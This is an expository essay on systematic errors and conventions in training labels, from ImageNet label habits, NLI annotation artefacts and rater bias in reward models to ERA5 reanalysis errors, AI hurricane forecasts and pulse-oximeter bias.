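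Beating the oracle in one class does not show that a model has learned a convention, though. Suppose there were no convention, and a model answered "desktop computer" for every such desk. It would match every picture labelled "desktop computer" and none labelled "monitor", "keyboard" or "desk", so it would easily beat the oracle in one class, lose in three, and match a quarter of the pictures overall. The results across classes are stronger evidence. When Beyer and colleagues plotted the accuracies for all 253 classes from lowest to highest, the best models' curves lay above the oracle's. A model that always gave the same label to similar pictures would not achieve that without a convention, because its gains in some classes would be offset by about equal losses in the classes that share their pictures.

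Models have learned to match ImageNet's labels even in some pictures where the label does not name the main object. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators pick out the main object in 10,000 pictures. Of the 2,156 that showed several objects, 650 had an ImageNet label naming an object that most annotators did not consider the main one. On these 650, models matched the ImageNet label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. This suggests that models don't agree with the labels only because they have learned to name the main object.

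One example is the pickelhaube, the spiked Prussian helmet. Pictures found by searching for "pickelhaube" often show a military uniform, which people regard as the main object, while pictures found by searching for "military uniform" seldom show the helmet. So when both appear, the recorded label is probably "pickelhaube", and models tend to give that label. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models do this by using the regularity in the search results.

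The pattern also appears in a much larger group of models. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) sorted the errors of 962 models. As accuracy increased, the number of "errors" that named something actually in the picture rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to models exploiting the labelling habits, though they did not test that explanation separately.

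Automatic cleaning does not solve the problem. Beyer and colleagues used one of their best models to discard training pictures whose labels differed from its predictions, about a tenth of the total. This helped, and with very long training a standard network's accuracy on ReaL rose from 81.6% to 83.3%. But if the model has learned the "pickelhaube" convention, its predictions will match the labels that follow it, and the filter will keep them.

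### Rankings on mislabelled pictures

In all these pictures the recorded label was at least one correct answer. Where the label is wrong, a model that has learned the pattern of the errors should do badly. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels clashed with a model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3%, with a range from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches.

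These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. ImageNet's rate was 6%. Experts who also examined unflagged ImageNet pictures found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total nearer 20%. More than half of these problem pictures had two correct labels. Volkov and colleagues, who count such pictures separately, found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet class.

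Northcutt and colleagues then ranked 34 models twice on the 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which most workers agreed on a different label. With the original, wrong labels, the large network NASNet came first and the small ResNet-18 came last. With the corrected labels, NASNet dropped to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first.

None of these pictures had been in the training data, so NASNet could not have memorised their labels. It still gave them the wrong label more often than any other model did, which suggests that the errors follow a pattern. Northcutt and colleagues point out that this is not overfitting in the usual sense, since a model that learns the pattern scores better on new examples with the same kind of labels.

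They could not tell why the larger models did this. The models may have fitted the errors in the training labels more closely, or their developers may have tuned them on the same test pictures, errors included. Or the corrected labels may differ from the training labels in ways that hurt large models more.

The choice of pictures may also have exaggerated the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet examples, and a picture counted as correctable only if workers preferred the alternative label from that model's predictions. This favours models that resemble a ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. Some of the corrections were also doubtful, since on a sample of flagged pictures the workers chose the alternative label in 24.7% of cases and experts in only 17.7%.

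Across the full test set, correcting or removing the errors barely changed the rankings, because correctable pictures made up only 2.9% of those with a settled label. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the share of correctable pictures would have to rise to about 9% before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50. Many companies' data may well be that noisy.

More recently, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had trained annotators relabel the pictures from 625 classes instead of relying on a ResNet's flags. The annotators found that 1,894 pictures had exactly one correct label, which differed from the original. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels and ranked first of 13 models overall, came 12th on these pictures with 26.8%. InternVL3.5, a general model that answers questions about pictures, ranked 11th overall but first on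 these pictures, with 39.0%. As in the earlier study, EVA-02 stayed first on the full set of corrected labels.

When Volkov and colleagues extended the work to all thousand classes, the new labels raised the scores of general models such as GPT-5.4 by five to six points, but EVA-02's by only 0.05. This fits the idea that EVA-02's old score already included credit for having learned the conventions. But the annotators saw suggestions from other models as they worked, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators' decisions.

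Wrong labels are more common in collections of pictures that models fail on, because a good model's correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that a group of classifiers all got wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 36% of them are mislabelled. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had experts review all 676 apparent mistakes of a leading model. In 298 cases, the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was at fault. For example, the model answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough".

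### Give-away words

Annotators sometimes write the examples as well as the labels, so their habits can end up in the text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. If the caption is "A man plays guitar on a stage", an easy way to contradict it is "Nobody is on the stage".

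Many workers evidently wrote contradictions the easy way, by adding a negative word. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of a contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis. Researchers call such traces of workers' habits *annotation artefacts*.

The labels in this case are correct, because "Nobody is on the stage" does contradict the caption. But a model can get the label right without using the caption. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that, when trained on the hypotheses alone, a simple word-counting model reached 64% accuracy and BERT, an early language model, reached 72%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. A good score on SNLI therefore partly measures how well a model has learned the workers' writing habits.

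The habit was easier to exploit when GPT-4 wrote the hypotheses instead of the workers. The same two models, still trained only on SNLI's human-written sentences, scored 82% and 88%. The scores are not enough to tell whether GPT-4 picked up the habit from human text or found the same shortcut on its own.

Such artefacts are avoidable. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, on which two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 77 and 88 out of 100 when given both sentences, but only 21 to 29 when given the hypothesis alone. This result rules out only the give-aways that those models could use. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, as in the SNLI experiment, would be a harder test.

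### Raters who like familiar phrasing

The raters whose comparisons train reward models also share conventions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour familiar phrasing, meaning the answer to which a language model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a partial explanation of why tuned chatbots write more uniformly than the models they started from. Language models used as judges are also biased, for example towards longer answers.

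A small tilt in the ratings can have a large effect on the chatbot. Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the more familiar one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of d = 0.4. Developers usually tune the chatbot to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, the tuning multiplies the odds of the familiar answer by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, that factor is e⁴, or about 55, so a chatbot that used to give each answer half the time will now give the familiar one 98% of the time.

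*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences would still include their preference for conventional text.

Other rater habits work in a similar way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge answers by superficial features. It also describes raters who must enter a preference they don't have, though their ratings average out if they choose at random. *compar:IA* (2026), about a French government website where people compare chatbots, mentions evidence that the opening of an answer influences raters too much, and that models trained on such ratings can learn the same habit.

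It is debatable whether a liking for familiar phrasing is an error. The ratings may be accurate as a measure of which answer people enjoy reading, but they contain a systematic error as a measure of which answer is correct or most useful. *compar:IA* concedes that the effect of style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to make this distinction by treating labelling as measurement. In the simpler version of their framework, every item has one true answer, and an annotator's label depends on

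true answer + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + slip of the moment

An annotator's slips are random error, and their consistent tendency is a personal equation. A difficult item can mislead all annotators in the same direction, so hiring more of them may not help. In their fuller version, Chew and colleagues also allow the true answer to differ between people, and they add a term for these stable differences in interpretation, separate from error. For example, one reader may find a remark offensive and another may find it harmless, and both may be applying their own standards correctly.

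The framework was tried on 500 inference items from the VariErr collection. Four annotators had labelled each item and written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An error can therefore be defined either as a label that departs from the consensus or as one that the annotator who gave it later rejects.

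The two definitions gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on these items as on others, though this figure is partly circular because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. The odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on others. People who disagreed with the majority on these items mostly stood by their labels, which suggests that much of the disagreement was legitimate.

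Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one, but their figures suggest a mixture of the two. By their criterion, if truths are individual, the variance between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge should be large compared with the variance between items. The variance was 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. Only the variance in how strictly people judged was larger, at 1.16. These estimates are uncertain because they come from four annotators and one task. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

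The distinction between conventions and errors is still useful for ImageNet. "Desk" and "monitor" are both defensible labels for a picture of a desk with a monitor, so a model that usually outputs one of them has learned a convention, and its label isn't false. Labeling a school bus "passenger car" is an error, but a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish errors from conventions.

But the framework relies on disagreement between annotators, and a convention that everyone follows produces none. If every annotator accepts "quill" for the feather boa, the calculation treats "quill" as the true answer, and so does a majority vote. Beyer and colleagues found the mistake only when they put "feather boa" on the list beside "quill" and asked raters about both.

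## Physical instruments: drift, replacement and coarse resolution

When every annotator follows the same convention, the labels alone don't reveal it. Errors in physical instruments are easier to notice, because two ships often measure the same stretch of sea on the same day, and physics limits how far their readings should differ. Even so, systematic errors have remained in weather records for decades, and AI weather models train on such records.

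### Making a reanalysis

To start a forecast, a weather model needs values for the whole atmosphere, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only parts of it, at different times. A *reanalysis* fills the gaps by fitting a physical model to the observations, which produces a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, ERA5 uses the forecasting system that the centre ran in 2016 and gives hourly weather on a 31 km grid. AI developers usually use it at 0.25° of latitude and longitude, about 28 km at the equator.

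In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain that ERA5 combines observations with earlier forecasts in 12-hour windows. For each window, the software looks for the run of simulated weather that best fits both. The result has a value in every grid cell, including cells where nobody measured anything.

The compromise is easiest to see for a single temperature. Suppose the forecast is f, with a typical error of σ_f, and an observation is o, with a typical error of σ_o. If the errors are random and independent, the best combination of the two is

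reanalysis = f + K(o − f), where K = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_o²)

If the forecasts are always 1 °C too cold and the observations are right on average, the reanalysis is too cold by 1 − K degrees. When σ_f and σ_o are equal, K is 0.5 and the reanalysis is 0.5 °C too cold. If its makers trust the forecast too much and set σ_f to half of σ_o, K drops to 0.2 and the error grows to 0.8 °C. More observations raise K and shrink the error, so a reanalysis can appear to warm when a new satellite starts supplying data, even if the air temperature hasn't changed.

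ERA5 has had a problem of this kind in the stratosphere, where its physical model tends to be too cold. UCAR's *ERA5.1* attributes a cold error there to estimates of the forecast's errors that were unsuitable for the years before 2006. In 2006, measurements that use signals from navigation satellites became plentiful enough to limit this cold tendency. ECMWF re-ran 2000 to 2006 with the estimates it had used for 1979 to 1999 and released the result as ERA5.1.

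Developers know that ERA5 has errors, but they train on it because, as Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) write in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, it is the best public representation of past atmospheric conditions. It is also complete and regular, which suits neural networks. A typical model receives ERA5's map of the weather at one moment and predicts the map six hours later, and training penalises any difference from ERA5's map for that time. Because ERA5 supplies both the input and the target, training treats its systematic errors as part of the weather.

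### Buckets, engine rooms and buoys

Sea-surface temperature records go back much further than ERA5, and they show how much a change of instruments can matter. *Combining Statistical, Physical, and Historical Evidence to Improve Historical Sea-Surface Temperature Records* (Chan, 2021) reviews more than 130 million ship measurements made since the 1850s. Until the 1940s, sailors took most of them by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Evaporation cooled the water on deck, so the early readings were about 0.4 °C too cold on average. Readings from a canvas bucket could be half a degree colder than those from a wooden one under the same conditions.

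On ships with engines, crews could use a safer method and read the temperature of the cooling water at the intake. The engine room warmed that water, so these readings were 0.1 to 0.3 °C too high. Buoys have supplied most of the data since the 1990s. They touch the sea directly and have smaller errors, although their sensors can drift with age and small organisms can grow on them. Recent ship readings are about 0.1 °C warmer than readings from nearby buoys.

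A switch from buckets to engine intakes therefore looks like a warming of at least half a degree, while the whole planet warmed by less than 1 °C in the twentieth century. Switches have also gone the other way, and researchers have traced a sudden drop of about 0.3 °C in the record at the end of the Second World War to the differences between engine-room and bucket readings. More recently, errors in ship readings hid some of the warming. Chan cites an estimate that they lowered the trend by 0.064 °C per decade between 2000 and 2014, when many climate scientists were trying to explain why warming had slowed.

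Some errors arose long after the sailors had written down their readings. Standard maps for 1908 to 1941 showed the North Atlantic warming twice as fast as the global average while the Northwest Pacific cooled. Natural ocean cycles were a possible explanation, but in *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming*, Chan, Kent and colleagues (2019) looked for differences between the people who had kept the records. They sorted the bucket readings into 46 groups by country and by "deck", the set of punched cards that stored a reading. They then paired readings from different groups taken within 300 km and two days of each other, which gave 6.1 million comparisons. The average offsets between groups ranged from −0.3 to +0.6 °C.

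The Japanese readings had turned cold in the 1930s. More than 99% of those from 1933 to 1941 came from a single deck, which held only whole degrees because, according to its manual, whoever transferred the readings to the cards had dropped the decimals instead of rounding. The US Air Force digitised the readings, according to *bucket list*, an article from Harvard's engineering school.

Chan and colleagues expected the missing decimals to lower the average by 0.46 °C, based on the digits in an earlier Japanese deck. They found that it was lower by 0.35 ± 0.07 °C, and suggest that other differences between the decks may explain the gap. Comparing sea temperatures with night-time air temperatures, a common check, would not have revealed this error because the digitisers had cut the decimals off the air temperatures too.

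A constant error in one group of readings can also create a false trend if the group's share of the data changes. One deck of unknown nationality was 0.22 °C too cold in the North Atlantic. It supplied 41% of the readings there from 1908 to 1912, but under 1% during the First World War and 7% afterwards. It therefore lowered the average by about 0.09 °C (0.41 × 0.22) before the war and by under 0.02 °C after it, which made the ocean appear to warm by about 0.07 °C. In the full calculation, this deck's effect on the trend is 0.05 °C.

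The table shows the sea's total warming over the period, both before and after Chan and colleagues corrected for the differences between groups. It also includes warming at land stations for comparison, where they had that data.

| Region, 1908–1941 | Before correction | After correction | Nearby land |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific | 0.31 °C | 0.55 °C | – |
| North Atlantic | 0.85 °C | 0.65 °C | – |
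| Northwest Pacific | −0.06 °C | 0.34 °C | 0.33 °C |
| Northwest Atlantic | 0.91 °C | 0.64 °C | 0.32 °C |

The correction did not use data from the land stations, so the close match in the Northwest Pacific is good evidence that it worked there. In the Northwest Atlantic, the sea still appears to have warmed twice as much as the land, so something may be wrong there. The correction also raised the global trend's margin of error to 0.10 °C, from 0.03 °C in one of the standard records, because averaging more readings from a group does not reduce the error they share.

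Comparing groups of buckets, like Bessel's comparisons with his colleagues, cannot reveal an error they all share, because it cancels out of every pair. Chan and colleagues had to estimate the shared error separately, from the physics of how buckets lose heat. A later study suggests that such estimates fell short. Scimex's *Early 20th century oceans might have been warmer than we thought* reports that between 1900 and 1930, global temperatures inferred from ocean data average 0.26 °C colder than those inferred from land data. The researchers suspect a remaining bucket error, though they say correcting it would not change the total warming since the mid-nineteenth century.

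AI weather models commonly train on data from 1979 onwards, so the Japanese punched cards hardly affect them, but the change from ships to buoys falls within that period. According to ECMWF's specification, ERA5 also changed its supplier of sea temperature maps in September 2007, when the spacing of those maps went from 0.25° to 0.05°.

### Four joins in ERA5

ERA5 also has joins, because ECMWF saved time by producing it in several parallel streams, each covering a different span of years. Each stream starts afresh, so the values just before and after a join can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the weather.

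Yermakov and colleagues dealt with this when they trained a new version of ACE, a family of climate emulators from the Allen Institute for AI. A climate emulator is a fast neural network that imitates a climate model. ACE predicts the weather six hours ahead, takes its own prediction as the next starting point, and repeats this until it has simulated decades. The training data ran from 1979 to 2008 and contained four joins, at the starts of April 1986, August 1993, January 1994 and January 2000. (The last is also where the years that ECMWF re-ran for ERA5.1 begin.)

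A training example that straddles the last join takes its input, the weather at 18:00 on 31 December 1999, from one stream and its target, the weather at midnight, from the next. If the second stream is 0.1 °C colder over some region, the difference appears in the example as a sudden cooling of the atmosphere there. Yermakov and colleagues therefore cut the data at all four joins so that no example spans a join.

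They did not train a model without the cuts for comparison, so nobody knows how much the cuts helped. The effect was probably small, since only four of the roughly 44,000 six-hour steps in 30 years cross a join. But the precaution takes almost no work when the dates are known.

Cutting the data removes the jump but not the difference in level. Data after January 2000 still contain the second stream's errors, and a model could learn each stream's errors separately if its inputs revealed the date. Atmospheric carbon dioxide can reveal it because its annual average rises every year. Yermakov and colleagues warn that an emulator can use carbon dioxide to infer the date instead of learning how the gas warms the planet. When other researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level in one ACE model, the model failed to warm at the expected rate.

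A version of ACE that was not given carbon dioxide, and so could not use it as a clock, underestimated the warming even though it received the rising sea temperatures. Yermakov and colleagues improved on this by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at a time during training, so that the network could not depend on any single one. They also had it predict temperatures relative to the global average surface temperature. With both changes, the simulated trend for 2015 to 2024 was 0.18 °C per decade below ERA5's, compared with 0.28 °C per decade below with the second change alone.

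Slow drift has no single date at which to split the record. A sensor that drifts upward by 0.1 °C a year adds only 0.00007 °C of error in six hours, too little to notice in any one training example, but 1 °C in ten years. The usual test, comparing an emulator's trend with ERA5's as Yermakov and colleagues do, would not expose the drift either. If ERA5 contained such a drift, an emulator that reproduced it would score better than one that did not.

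### Why AI models make hurricanes too weak

Coarse spatial resolution causes a much larger error, especially in the most dangerous storms. The strongest winds of a hurricane blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Suppose this ring crosses a grid cell 28 km wide as a strip 8 km wide with winds of 120 knots (a knot is about 1.85 km/h), and the wind in the rest of the cell is 60 knots. The cell's average is (8 × 120 + 20 × 60)/28 = 77 knots, and hurricane force starts at 64 knots. That average is correct, but a town in the ring's path needs to prepare for winds of 120 knots.

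The usual standard for a storm's strength is IBTrACS, the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship, which collects the positions, wind speeds and pressures that weather agencies settle on for each storm after reviewing the evidence. In *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ERA5's maps with IBTrACS before any forecasting. In the North Atlantic, ERA5's storm winds were off by 22 knots on average, and those in an ECMWF analysis with a finer grid of 0.1° were off by 17 knots. In the western North Pacific, the errors were 15 and 11 knots.

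The finer grid thus removed only about a quarter of the error. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025) note in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* that reanalyses underestimate storm winds by more than their coarse grids would suggest. The Japanese reanalysis JRA-3Q has a coarser grid than ERA5, at 0.375°, but Han, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5*, found that its storms had more realistic strengths. For the years since 1979, their software also found 90% of the storms in IBTrACS when it searched JRA-3Q, but only 78% in ERA5.

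Part of that advantage arises because the Japanese team inserts an artificial vortex for each storm IBTrACS lists, matched to its recorded pressure, which makes JRA-3Q agree with IBTrACS to some extent. That cannot be the only reason, because JRA-3Q also contained fewer storms that IBTrACS lacks (6% of those found, against 11% for ERA5). Han and colleagues also found that ERA5 captures more of the known storms in recent decades than in earlier ones, as the observations improved. Anyone who counted storms in ERA5 alone could mistake some of that improvement for a change in the climate.

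AI models trained on ERA5 also produce storms that are too weak. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) forecast winds almost 29 knots too weak on average for the storms of 2025. They attribute this to both the coarse grid and the way ECMWF trained the model.

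Training on squared error can weaken forecast storms even when the records are perfect. Suppose a storm with a central pressure of 950 hectopascals (hPa; lower means stronger) has an equal chance of being in either of two grid cells in three days, and the other cell will have an ordinary pressure of 1010 hPa. A forecast that picks one cell is exactly right half the time and wrong by 60 hPa in both cells the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5 × 60² = 1800 per cell. A forecast of 980 hPa in both cells is always wrong by 30 hPa, so its average squared error is 30² = 900 per cell. Training therefore favours the second forecast, which predicts the correct average for each cell, but its lowest pressure is 30 hPa too high and its pressure pattern doesn't match any real storm.

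Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, separated the two causes to a useful extent. They trained three models that closely resemble AIFS and tested them on the storms of 2022 to 2024:

| Training records | Furthest prediction in training | Storm strength in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | 6 hours | Clearly too weak from 12 hours on |
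| ERA5, then ECMWF's operational analyses | 6 hours | About as good as ECMWF's physical model, and better beyond 36 hours |
| ERA5, then ECMWF's operational analyses | 72 hours | Far too weak |

The last two models learned from the same records, so they differ because of their training. Training on predictions up to 72 hours ahead, as ECMWF does for AIFS, makes forecasts more accurate overall, but a storm's position is uncertain that far ahead, so the network learns to blur the storm. The first two models were both trained on six-hour steps but on different records, though the second also had more training.

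Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, shows the size of the effect. Its observed central pressure was 944 hPa. Four days ahead, the model trained only on six-hour steps predicted 946 hPa, ECMWF's physical model predicted 959, and the model trained on longer forecasts predicted 971.

But these results are for pressure, which Gomez and colleagues say ERA5 represents better than wind. Better training may help less with winds that the records themselves understate. Results from GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, suggest this. GenCast generates many separate possible forecasts, so it does not need to blur them into one. Yet Alet and colleagues found that its storms were still much too weak when they read the wind directly off its maps. They got better results by estimating the wind from the central pressure with a formula they had fitted to past storms.

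### Correcting the forecast with a second record

Maier-Gerber and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a second, smaller system to predict AIFS's errors. This system takes the storm's forecast track and strength and the forecast winds, temperatures and humidity around it, and outputs a correction to the wind speed and pressure. One part uses decision trees, and the other uses a neural network that processes maps of the conditions around the storm. They trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and gave extra weight to those that strengthened rapidly.

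For the 2025 storms, which the system had not been trained on, the average wind error shrank from almost −29 knots to about −2. The typical size of the error, regardless of direction, fell by roughly two-thirds, to about 11 knots. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, it fell from around 70 knots to about 23.

A correction this large is possible because the error is systematic. AIFS produces similar shortfalls under similar conditions, and those conditions are visible in its own forecast. Detecting the shortfall required a second record of the same storms, because a weak storm in the forecast matches a weak storm in the ERA5 reanalysis.

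Google DeepMind added the second record to the weather model's own training data. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which the company presented in *Nature* in August 2026. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and from IBTrACS records of almost 5,000 storms. It trained first on ERA5 alone, then on ERA5 and the storm records, and finally on the storm records and ECMWF's operational analyses.

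The network works with maps, but a storm record is a short row of numbers, so the developers had to convert each record into maps. One map gives the probability that the storm's centre is at each point, as a smooth blob around the recorded position. Other maps give the maximum wind, central pressure and size that the storm would have if its centre were at that point. The network predicts these maps alongside the ordinary weather, and software reads the storm's track and strength from them.

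On the storms of 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind says this surprised scientists, who had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid. The model has a resolution of 28 km, the same as ERA5.

Alet and colleagues ran two comparisons that help to explain the gain in strength forecasts. When they used the traditional method to find storms on the ordinary weather maps, training the network with storm records made a negligible difference to the strength forecasts. When they used a network trained with storm records, reading the new storm maps directly was consistently better than the traditional method. The storm records therefore did little to strengthen the storms on the ordinary maps, but they gave the network a separate output for the strength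 that IBTrACS would report.

The same network can therefore give two winds for one storm, a weaker one in its weather map and a stronger one in its storm output. Each is a good prediction of the record used to train that output. The 28 km data contain the information needed to predict the stronger wind, but training only on ERA5 does not teach a network to predict it.

### The storm archive's own conventions

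The stronger wind is closer to the truth, but Gomez and colleagues point out that IBTrACS gives wind speeds only in steps of 5 knots and pressures in steps of 5 hPa. If agencies round to the nearest step, rounding changes a wind by at most 2.5 knots, which is small next to typical forecast errors of 11 knots. But it can matter at a threshold, such as the one for rapid intensification, which is a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A rise from 62.4 to 87.6 knots is only 25.2 knots, but the archive shows a rise from 60 to 90, which counts as rapid. A rise from 62.6 to 92.4 knots is almost 30 knots, but the archive shows a rise of only 25, from 65 to 90.

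Agencies also define a storm's wind speed differently. US agencies report the highest one-minute average, while some others use ten-minute averages. A ten-minute average can never exceed the highest of the ten one-minute averages within it, so agencies that use the longer period tend to report lower speeds for the same storm. As in the earlier thermometer example, a model trained on both kinds of report, without knowing which agency supplied each number, would learn something in between.

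Alet and colleagues avoided this by taking the US figures for all oceans. They also gave the network an additional target, the average of winds from agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia after conversion to the US scale. They converted each agency's winds using a straight line fitted to storms from 1979 to 2015 that both it and a US agency had rated. This puts all the agencies on one scale, with the US figures as the reference, but the fit cannot show which agency is more accurate.

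In the *Peer Review File*, one referee asks for an explicit discussion of how relying on US values affects data quality in oceans outside the US agencies' own area. The referee also asks whether the model might wrongly apply what it learned from the plentiful, high-quality North Atlantic records to storms in the Indian Ocean.

Older entries are less reliable everywhere, particularly those from before good satellite images, so Gomez and colleagues used only storms from 2013 on. Han and colleagues suspect that IBTrACS lacks some early storms. In the southern oceans before 1979, both reanalyses contain many storms that IBTrACS doesn't list, and some may be real storms that the agencies missed. A test against IBTrACS would count even the real ones as false alarms.

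Forecasters mostly test their models on the same archive, so a convention that a model picked up in training also improves its test score. Even *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark meant to make comparisons fair, builds on IBTrACS. Such a test can show that AIFS was 29 knots too weak, because no plausible difference between agencies is that large. It is less suited to deciding between two models whose errors differ by a knot or two.

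### Oxygen readings and skin colour

A medical instrument's error can depend on the patient, just as the errors of a thermometer or a grid depend on the weather and the place. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it. It uses the light that gets through to estimate the blood's oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, and the device can overstate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin. A blood sample from an artery gives a more reliable value, but taking one is painful and slow, so hospitals mostly rely on the oximeter.

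In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues measured the difference by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. They examined readings between 92% and 96%, which most clinicians would find reassuring. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, in 11.7% of these cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The researchers had patients' recorded race but no measurement of skin colour, so the figures show only indirectly how the error depends on pigment.

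Suppose a hospital used the oximeter log to train a model that warns of low oxygen. The log would list all these hidden cases as normal, and the model would learn not to warn about similar patients. It would appear to work well for everyone when tested against the log. If the model were also given each patient's race or skin colour, it could match the log even better by reproducing the difference between the groups.

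The outcome is different when the reading is only an input. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking* (2024) compared otherwise identical models that received oxygen levels from either oximeters or blood samples. One task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. Among patients whose oximeter had overstated their oxygen by more than three percentage points, the models with blood samples identified 63% of those who died, and the models with oximeter readings identified 59%.

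That loss is modest. A death is recorded correctly whatever the oximeter showed, so training penalises a model that relies on a falsely reassuring reading, and the model can partly compensate by using other signs of illness. AIFS's correction works in the same way, with a faulty forecast as its input and a better record as its target. A model trained to predict the oximeter reading itself gets no such penalty.

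## Records of a neighbouring quantity: proxies, first releases and resolution rules

Researchers call a record a *proxy* when it is used to stand in for a neighbouring quantity. A hospital's bills, for example, may record exactly what each patient's care cost and still be a poor guide to how ill each patient was. The airport thermometer's log has the same problem when somebody uses it for the city centre. A better oximeter would remove the error from the hospital's oxygen log, but a better instrument would not help with these records, because they already describe their own quantities correctly.

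*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) names the two problems separately. "Label measurement bias" occurs when a record measures the right quantity but with errors that differ between groups of people; the paper's example is the oximeter. A "construct gap" is a mismatch between the quantity recorded and the quantity wanted.

A model learns the recorded values whether they are wrong or accurately measure a different quantity. Suppose a group of patients needs $9,000 of care a year but receives only $7,000. A model trained on their bills will learn $7,000, just as it would if they had received all the care and a faulty billing system had lost $2,000 of it. The hospital can fix a faulty billing system, but if the bills are already correct, it has to find another record of how much care patients need.

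### Health costs as a record of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically picked out patients in the top 3% of scores for its care programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

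The software predicts the cost of a patient's care from the previous year's insurance claims. It does not use race, and its predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995, so anyone checking the scores against the bills would have found little wrong.

According to their medical records, Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor because of transport, jobs or childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own attitudes.

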